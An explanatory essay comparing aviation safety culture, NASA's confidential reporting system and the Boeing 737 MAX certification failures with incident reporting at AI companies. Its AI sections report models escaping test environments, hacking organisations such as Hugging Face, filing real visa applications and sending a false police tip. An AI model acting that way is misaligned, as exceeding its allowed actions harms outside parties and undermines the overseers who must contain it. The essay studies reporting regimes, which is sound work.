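# Lessons from aviation safety culture and Boeing's 737 MAX for AI companies

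## Safety culture in aviation and why AI companies are compared with it

Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that shape how people in an organisation act on safety, including when no rule or inspector compels them. Commercial aviation has used the idea for decades, alongside older tools such as licensing, inspection and accident investigation, and airline flying has become extremely safe over that time. Researchers and campaigners now ask what companies building advanced artificial intelligence could learn from aviation. These companies could also learn from aviation's failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, and killed 346 people, although the US aviation regulator had certified the design.

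### How safe airline flying has become

Worldwide, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to calculations by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. They put the recent risk at about one in 80 million for the group of countries that includes the United States. A newer Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, which uses data from 2016 to 2025 with some series ending a year or two earlier, estimated about one death per 90.9 billion passenger miles of commercial flying, according to Hoodline's *Seattle fliers safer in the air than on the marathon route* (2026). The study also estimated that a day of skiing is 73 times riskier than boarding an airliner, as AviationPros reported in *How safe is air travel really*.

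Private flying in the same country has a much worse record. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* lists 321 deaths in US civil aviation in 2024. None were on a scheduled airline, and 300 were on board aircraft in general aviation, which covers private and recreational flying.

The United States had gone about 16 years without a major fatal airline disaster (Axios, *Is it safe to fly?*, 2025) when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. With so few accidents, one or two now move the statistics. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, publishes a "fatality risk" that weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. In North America, this rose from zero in 2024 to 0.21 per million flights in 2025 (IATA, 2026), equivalent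 to two accidents without survivors in roughly 9.5 million flights.

People disagree about whether the US air safety system has begun to weaken. In March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport, and both pilots died. *US aviation safety under scrutiny* (Wood, 2026) discusses that crash alongside a series of near misses, including one at Austin in February 2023, when controllers cleared a FedEx cargo plane and a Southwest airliner to use the same runway. In November 2026, the journalist James Fallows argued that the foundations of US air safety may be cracking. The government's accident investigators took the unusual step of publicly accusing his article of sensationalism, as *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) describes.

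None of these figures shows what made flying safer, which is the harder problem for anyone who wants to copy aviation. Barnett and Reig Torra set out to measure the trend more than to explain it. Barnett credits a mixture of better technology (such as collision-avoidance equipment), extensive training and the work of government agencies. IATA's figures suggest that safety audits may help, since airlines on its audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. But airlines that seek out and pass an audit may already have been better run. A company in another industry that adopts only one part of aviation's system has no reason to expect the same results.

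### The layers behind the record

Certification is the most familiar layer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, and its safety office also approves production, monitors aircraft in service and certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines. Manufacturers' employees do part of this work on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification.

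Reporting incidents that hurt nobody also helps keep aviation safe. The main US channel for these reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary and confidential programme that NASA has run with FAA funding since 1976.

When an accident happens, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA and has no power to regulate or punish. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* defines its job as finding the probable cause of every US civil aviation accident and recommending how to prevent the next one. Its investigators try to look beyond the person who made the last mistake. After the experimental spacecraft SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight in 2014, for example, the Board faulted the company that built it for failing to guard against a single human error causing a catastrophe. Homendy (2026), who chaired the Board's meeting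 on the Potomac crash, gave that example in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* and credited this approach with much of aviation's progress.

The same speech shows that recommendations can have little effect without enforcement. The Board first called for collision-avoidance systems in all civil aircraft after a 1969 collision that killed 83 people. Homendy said the causes of the 2025 crash included the failure of whole organisations to act on data they already had and to heed repeated recommendations. Many countries do worse than the Board at investigating accidents. By IATA's count, states completed only 63% of their accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations.

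The pooling of safety data between competitors is the layer of aviation safety with the fewest parallels in other industries. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety. Higgins (2025) explains in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that pooling allowed analysts, who once opened flight recorders only after a crash, to study recorder data from routine flights alongside staff reports and look for patterns that tend to come before accidents.

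### What a safety culture consists of

All of these layers depend on people inside airlines and factories who notice problems and report them. The psychologist James Reason gave the standard account of what makes people do this in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, which divides safety culture into components that an organisation can build one at a time.

In a reporting culture, people tell the organisation about errors and near misses, including their own. A first officer who sets the wrong altitude and corrects it before anyone notices still files a report. Few people would do that without a just culture, which punishes reckless or deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. In a just culture, a mechanic can admit to having left a tool in an engine bay and keep the job, but would lose it for signing off an inspection that never took place.

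Reports are of little use if nothing changes afterwards. In a flexible culture, the organisation changes procedures that cause errors. An airline might move a checklist item that crews keep missing because it comes up during their radio calls. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right lessons from past events and acts on them. Higgins gives the example of pilots sometimes forgetting to lower the landing gear, which the industry addressed with warning systems that alert them in time. In an informed culture, the people who run the operation know where the current dangers are. An airline's analysts might see from flight data that approaches to a certain runway are getting faster and less well aligned, and warn crews before anyone has an accident there.

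Writers differ on how the five fit together, though the difference matters little. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that Congress required to review Boeing, lists them side by side. Boeing had adopted the same five for its own programme. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) treats the informed culture as the whole and the other four as its parts.

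Theorists differ on how much of a culture an outsider can see. Reason thought that organisations could engineer a culture through practical measures and wrote that "there is nothing mystical about it". The organisational theorist Edgar Schein divided culture into three layers. Visible things, such as how a company rewards people, are at the top, stated values are below them, and the core consists of shared assumptions so familiar that neither staff nor leaders can readily put them into words. If Reason is right, an assessor can learn a good deal by checking which practices exist and whether people use them. On Schein's view, those checks could miss the shared assumptions, which matter most.

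The FAA has run into this difficulty when assessing itself. In 2022 its safety office surveyed its staff with a general questionnaire about organisational style. Only 30% replied, and the National Academies' committee thought that drawing any conclusion about safety from the answers required a considerable leap. The next year the office asked about safety itself, and the response rate rose to 37%, still far below the 70% or more that the US nuclear regulator gets. The committee cautioned that even a good survey captures only the surface of a culture at one moment.

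### Safety management systems, and the 737 MAX

A safety management system (SMS) is the formal counterpart of safety culture. It is a company's process for managing safety risks, and it has four parts. Safety policy sets out what management commits to and who is accountable for it. Risk management means identifying hazards, judging how serious they are and deciding what to do about them. Safety assurance uses audits and monitoring to test whether those measures work in practice. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

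An inspector can examine a safety management system (SMS) more directly than a safety culture, because most of an SMS exists as documents, meetings and records. But these are limited as evidence of safety, since employees may fill in the hazard forms and leave out a hazard that would delay a delivery. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, warns in its safety manual that a company that has met every safety management requirement but lacks a positive safety culture is "likely to underperform".

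Boeing was slow to adopt a formal safety management system (SMS). When the FAA asked manufacturers in 2009 about a possible SMS rule, Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but preferred voluntary adoption, and that the benefits to its own safety and compliance were "expected to be small". The FAA's 2015 rule covered only certain air operators, not manufacturers, but Boeing agreed that year to set up an SMS as part of a legal settlement with the agency.

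The 737 MAX crisis began in October 2018, when Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020. The FAA also accepted the safety management system (SMS) of Boeing's airliner division in 2020. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which among other reforms ordered an expert review of Boeing. The review panel began work in March 2023. In January 2024, with the review almost finished, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) tore away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX climbing out of Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The review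 panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's written SMS procedures matched the international and FAA frameworks, but that many of the people who were supposed to use them found them confusing.

### Who compares AI companies with aviation

Higgins, who teaches aviation at the University of North Dakota, presents the aviation industry as a model for AI companies. Higgins cites about 185,000 deaths in more than 89,000 accidents since powered flight began, and says that for most of that time the industry learned by reconstructing crashes. Higgins sees AI companies at the same early stage, each working on safety alone and mostly reacting after something has gone wrong, and proposes that they move past it faster than aviation did. They would join regulators and academics in a body like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and every AI product would have a button that sends reports of unsafe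 output to both that body and the company.

The proposal leaves out some of what made the aviation system work. Airlines share data on the understanding that they won't compete on safety, and Higgins does not explain what would lead rival AI companies to agree to the same. The button would also collect complaints from customers, whereas many of the most useful aviation reports come from pilots, controllers and mechanics, who know what should have happened. Their closest equivalents in AI are the staff who train and test the models.

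In *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used Boeing as a warning for AI companies. It argued that AI executives probably mean what they say about danger, but that their sincerity offers little protection. People facing a launch date take a shortcut they intend to take only once, and if this happens often enough, it becomes the way the organisation works. As evidence that this had started, the group quoted a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI and who wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". It concluded that self-regulation fails and that AI needs binding rules that are enforced.

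This is a persuasive account of how good intentions wear away, but it is incomplete as an argument for regulation, because Boeing was not simply regulating itself. It was subject to binding law and to a specialist agency that could refuse certification, and the MAX went into service anyway. So the case supports rules only if there is also some way to make sure that the people who enforce them learn what the company's own engineers know.

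Academic writers had made the connection earlier and on more technical grounds. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the ideas of the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work the NTSB also cites, to AI. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, so a part can work exactly as designed and still contribute to a disaster. In one of Dobbe's cases, the NTSB, which also investigates some road accidents, applied its air-crash methods to a product built on machine perception. In 2016 a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a truck in Florida, killing the car's driver. The Board acknowledged errors by both drivers but also found that the design had let the Tesla driver rely on the automation too heavily and for too long.

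These writers draw different lessons from aviation, but each lesson depends on knowledge of a danger reaching people who can act on it. Aviation relies on three mechanisms for this, and AI companies have adopted, or been urged to adopt, a counterpart to each. Confidential reporting lets employees describe mistakes and near misses without risking their careers. The people who carry out inspections often depend on the inspected company for their pay or access, because few others understand the product well enough. In safety culture assessments, outsiders interview a company's staff to find out whether the written procedures describe how the work is really done.

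## Confidential incident reporting in aviation and for AI

### How ASRS began

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it because airlines had no system for sharing such details, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

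The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots who used it were admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Within a year the FAA had turned to NASA, which knew aviation and had no power to punish anyone. NASA opened ASRS on 15 April 1976. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew the programme, NASA still says people come forward because they can write to someone other than their employer or regulator.

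### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an ordinary incident in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While Accascina was flying in California, a controller said to stay out of the controlled airspace around a major airport, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. Accascina understood it as permission to enter and flew through a corner of the airspace. No harm resulted, but another pilot could mishear an instruction in the same way when an airliner is in the way.

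A pilot in this position spends about half an hour filling in a form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see a continuing hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it. They also group reports of the same event and choose some for fuller analysis, and an analyst may phone the pilot to clarify a point.

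The system is confidential but not anonymous, because NASA knows who the pilot is while it analyzes the report. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, removes everything else that could identify the pilot, enters the account in a public database, and destroys the original.

The pilot keeps the strip as proof of having filed. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

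- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

This waiver puts the principle of just culture into a written rule. It is narrower than people outside aviation tend to assume. It covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it would not stop a private lawsuit, and it does not apply if the mistake leads to an accident.

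### What two million reports can show

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports. By April 2026 the totals had passed 2.3 million and 8,150, almost the same ratio. But alerts have become much rarer relative to reports since 2014. NASA lists 928,282 reports and 1,556 alerts for 2014 to 2023, about one alert for every 597 reports, compared with one for every 194 before that. This may be partly because airlines now forward reports in bulk from their own internal programmes. NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, and 85% of them arrive this way.

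A low ratio does not make the other reports worthless. Several people may describe one event, and many reports concern a slip that no repair would prevent. The alerts are often about small things. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA corrected a chart that showed aircraft circling a radio beacon in the wrong direction. Reports also inform research and rule-making. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight.

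ASRS can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots submitted 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics only 260, but that is weak evidence of which group makes more mistakes. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Safer flying or a loss of trust in the system could also produce such a drop, and the count alone would not show the cause.

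NASA calls the number of crashes ASRS has prevented "unknowable". The case for the system rests on specific fixes and on its users' opinions. The 640 comments NASA received on the programme in 2025 were overwhelmingly favourable, but people who comment on a reporting system are likely to be those who value it.

ASRS's most serious limit is that it has no authority to correct anything. US pilots used it to complain about the 737 MAX between the two crashes, and the aircraft kept flying. The January 2025 collision over the Potomac is a bigger example of recorded warnings that led to no action. In its preliminary findings that March, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and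 less than 200 feet apart vertically. More reports would not have helped much, since nobody with the power to move the helicopter route was obliged to respond to the existing ones.

### Copies in other industries

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for US railways on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration. Unlike in ASRS, each participating railway signs an agreement with the regulator, and the protection covers discipline by the employer as well as government penalties.

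But C3RS, the rail programme, is far smaller. NASA expects it to receive about 4,000 reports a year, and estimates that processing forms costs roughly $3 million annually for each programme, or about $24 per report in aviation and $750 in rail. The rail workforce is also smaller, and a single report might be worth far more than $750, so these figures don't show that C3RS is poor value. They do suggest that a new industry should not expect as many reports as aviation receives just because it has copied the design of aviation's programme.

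NASA adds that healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have built their own systems on the same model. The idea is popular, but it is harder to establish whether these systems have reduced injuries, for the same reason that nobody can count the crashes ASRS has prevented.

### What the law required after the Hugging Face incident

A reporting system might have helped with several recent incidents at AI companies. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

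California already had a reporting law, SB 53, which gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not reach the threshold. Laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the start of 2027, shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report one.

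The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified the office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But the Act may not have required OpenAI to report, because it defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, though its guidance isn't binding. GovAI points out that even when developers must report an incident, the Act does not require an independent investigation or oblige them to share the lessons with competitors.

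OpenAI published a technical report anyway and let an outside evaluator investigate. Companies have been less forthcoming on other occasions. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI later apologised for the Australian delay. By then it had published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

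All of these laws require reporting only after something close to a disaster. The United flight that missed the mountain in 1974 would not have met any of their thresholds.

### Three proposals for AI

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal that draws most openly on ASRS. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members of an industry coalition released a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft. Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and some near misses, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls.

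Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the draft timetable. A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90. A company would have to report even if it had believed its test environment was simulated, a rule that would apply to several of the summer's incidents.

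SAFE has less in common with ASRS than its backers suggest. ASRS doesn't take accident reports, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software that runs an AI agent, and can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. ASRS, by contrast, relies on what people remember and choose to write down, and NASA destroys the original reports. SAFE's members would have to preserve prompts, logs, identities and permissions. That may suit AI better, because a log of what an agent did is more reliable than a person's memory, but it also leaves the company with a detailed record of its own failure.

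GovAI, a research organisation, published its brief by Zaheed Kara in September. Kara wants governments to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the summer's breakouts happened. Kara also calls for independent investigation of serious cases, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it, and rules on what data developers must keep. Kara's other two recommendations are to pilot legal "safe harbours" that encourage early and candid reports, and to make developers plan their fixes, with follow-up checks and lessons shared across the industry.

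Only the safe harbour comes from ASRS. In aviation, the NTSB handles independent investigation, and the data rules resemble the requirement to carry flight recorders. Kara also demands follow-up that ASRS cannot provide, which addresses the weakness that the Washington collision exposed.

In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were NIST (a standards body), NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (a cybersecurity agency). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event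 that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

So a near miss under the federal definition is milder than one in aviation. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one online, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The department processed none of them. This was a near miss in aviation's terms because no harm followed, but it looks like a full incident under the federal definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition depends on harm, as aviation's does. Figures from different schemes can't be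 added together until the schemes use the same definition.

The White House has been firmer than the three agencies. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work. The United States has a definition and a demand for disclosure, but no federal statute clearly supports either.

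### Objections to copying ASRS

ASRS protects individuals. NASA's filing states that its reports come from people, not businesses, and the waiver goes to the pilot or mechanic who files. The AI proposals are mostly addressed to companies. Justin Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. That reluctance would be reasonable, because a company can save time and money by testing a model with weak containment, whereas a pilot gains nothing by mishearing a controller.

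The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is for companies. The agency generally forgoes a fine if a company reports a violation promptly and fixes it. A similar program for AI companies would be defensible, but it would leave out reporting by individuals, which is where aviation started. An engineer who has misconfigured a test environment needs a way to report the mistake outside the company without losing their job, and none of the three proposals focuses mainly on this.

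Lawsuits are a harder problem, because a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, recommended safe harbours for this reason, but SAFE has none. Its backers are relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is weak evidence, because security firms mostly share what attackers have done to them or their customers, which is less embarrassing than sharing what their own product did to other people.

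The US government has sent mixed signals about liability for AI companies. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for them, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). In October, Eastland (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

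An AI scheme could reconcile these positions by following ASRS, which waives a regulator's penalty but does not prevent lawsuits. A company that reported promptly would avoid a fine, but anyone it had harmed could still sue. Companies would probably say that this is not enough, because a near-miss report would become proof that they knew of the problem if the same failure later hurt someone. A rule that kept the report out of court, but not the underlying logs, would address most of that concern without hiding the facts from victims.

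Accascina objects that SAFE has no body playing NASA's role. Participating organisations would run it, with governments as "non-controlling observers", and the draft includes no international public institution. The Linux Foundation answers that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single vendor would control its findings. This addresses capture by one company but not interests all members share, such as keeping an embarrassing pattern quiet. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that the company involved could not decide alone.

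AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. Outsiders can't judge whether a closed exchange like that works, whereas anyone can search the ASRS database.

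Still, a public body does not have to receive every report first. Most ASRS reports now reach NASA through the airlines, and an industry exchange could pass on AI reports the same way. The receiving body would have to be one that companies do not fear. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House task force telling companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", which puts the task force in much the same position as the FAA in 1975.

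Even a trusted body can only receive reports of what somebody has noticed. A pilot usually knows within minutes that something has gone wrong. By contrast, when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic did not detect it until late September. A four-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that two-month delay. Flores made the related point that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray on radar whether or not its pilot reports it. Hugging Face was in a similar position to the controllers when it detected OpenAI's agents in its own systems. When a model misbehaves entirely inside the company that built it, only staff and any outsiders the company has let in can notice.

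## What outsiders missed before the 737 MAX crashes, and who inspects AI companies

### Why Boeing employees act for the FAA

Under delegated certification, the FAA has the manufacturer do much of the work of checking a new design. A Boeing employee called a unit member might review a test plan, watch engineers carry out the test and then find, on the FAA's behalf, that the part complies with its rules. The FAA decides which findings to leave to unit members and issues the final certificate itself.

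The FAA delegates mainly because it lacks the staff to do all the work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told senators in March 2019 that taking it all back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The engineers who best understand a new flight-control system also tend to be the ones designing it. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 unit members.

Unit members are supposed to judge a design as the FAA would, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them. The FAA used to pick individual Boeing engineers for this work, and they reported to the agency's specialists. In 2009 it began authorising Boeing as an organisation instead, and Boeing took over choosing and managing them. From then on, a unit member who refused to approve something held up their employer's project and usually had to explain the refusal to the employer before the FAA.

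Boeing had evidence that this caused problems. In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, it surveyed its unit members. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and they appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The survey can't show how many people approved something they shouldn't have, but an inspection system that depends on people speaking up is less reliable when many of them fear the consequences.

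The Committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and much of what follows comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

### How MCAS became dangerous

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position on the wing made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing originally designed MCAS to compensate by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

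Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. The minutes of a June 2013 meeting warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff therefore planned to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a unit member agreed. The House Committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the plan, although the FAA did know that MCAS existed.

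The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. In 2015 a unit member asked whether the system was vulnerable to this failure, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with the weakness. An alert that should have warned pilots when the sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering aircraft, while airlines had good reason to believe that the alert worked because it was a standard, certified feature.

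MCAS also became much more powerful during development. The original version could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, two leaders of the MAX programme approved a redesign that raised the limit to 2.5 degrees to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the movements as separate safety issues. Together, they meant that one faulty sensor could make MCAS repeatedly push the nose down by a large amount.

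Hours after the redesign won approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff had known about it, but the information had not reached the colleagues who needed it. The Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

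Boeing relied on the crew as its remaining safeguard, assuming that pilots could deal with a malfunction even though most did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". No rule required Boeing to share this with the FAA, and the Committee found no evidence that any of the four unit members who knew about the test did so.

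The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew to Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled until an off-duty pilot sitting behind them recognised the problem and told them to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had cut power to the stabilizer. The next crew didn't have that information or a third pilot to help them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

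### Who had the warnings

Most of the warnings before October 2018 stayed inside Boeing. In 2016 a unit member raised both conditions that later combined in the crashes, repeated activation and bad sensor data, but only with colleagues. In 2013 an engineer had proposed giving the MAX a computed airspeed reading to check against its instruments, as the 787 had. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

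Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, emailed the programme's general manager in June 2018 to say that schedule pressure was harming quality and that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When they met five weeks later, Pierson argued that the military would have stopped production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, the manager answered that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Pierson's warning was serious, but it concerned workmanship on the factory floor. The flaw in MCAS was in its design, and perfect workmanship would not have removed it, so counting the email as a prediction of the crashes would be hindsight. The exchange is useful as evidence of how Boeing handled bad news.

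The FAA could not have acted on a simulator result it had never seen, but it could have asked more questions. An international team reviewed the certification at the FAA's request and published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019). The team found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). An FAA engineer could read each document carefully and still not learn what the whole system would do. The team also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate (AIN, 2019).

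The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view in February 2021. According to AVweb, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but weaknesses in that process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. One weakness was that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology added to an old model. This is more troubling than a finding of broken rules, because better compliance would not have fixed these weaknesses.

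Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for decisions made after the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to stop the stabilizer from moving by itself but did not name MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming that 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the estimate became public only at a House hearing a year later.

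The House Committee titled its account of this analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The number looks damning now, but it covered an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for several decades. At the same rate, the chance of a second crash among the few hundred aircraft in service between the two crashes was roughly 1%. An official who trusted the estimate could have thought the wait tolerable, but trusting it was a mistake because it rested on the same assumption about pilots that the Lion Air crash had just put in doubt.

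Pilots also filed reports with ASRS in late 2018. Two described a MAX pitching nose-down soon after they engaged the autopilot. MCAS probably wasn't the cause, because it works only when the autopilot is off. In another report, a captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient" and objected to flying an aircraft whose systems nobody had properly explained. That complaint was correct, and the FAA already had the means to check it because it had approved the manual.

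### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept delegated certification but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. For makers of large airliners, the main changes were these:

- The FAA approves each unit member individually.
- Unit members have FAA advisers, and the company may not obstruct direct contact between them and the agency.
- A supervisor who interferes with a unit member's work can face a civil penalty.
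- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that operates the controls without a command from the crew.

The last two requirements would have made Boeing disclose what MCAS did and made the FAA examine the assumption that pilots would cope with it. The protections for unit members address a more general problem, and their effect is less certain because Boeing still pays the members. The expert panel that reported in 2024 found that Boeing could still retaliate against them.

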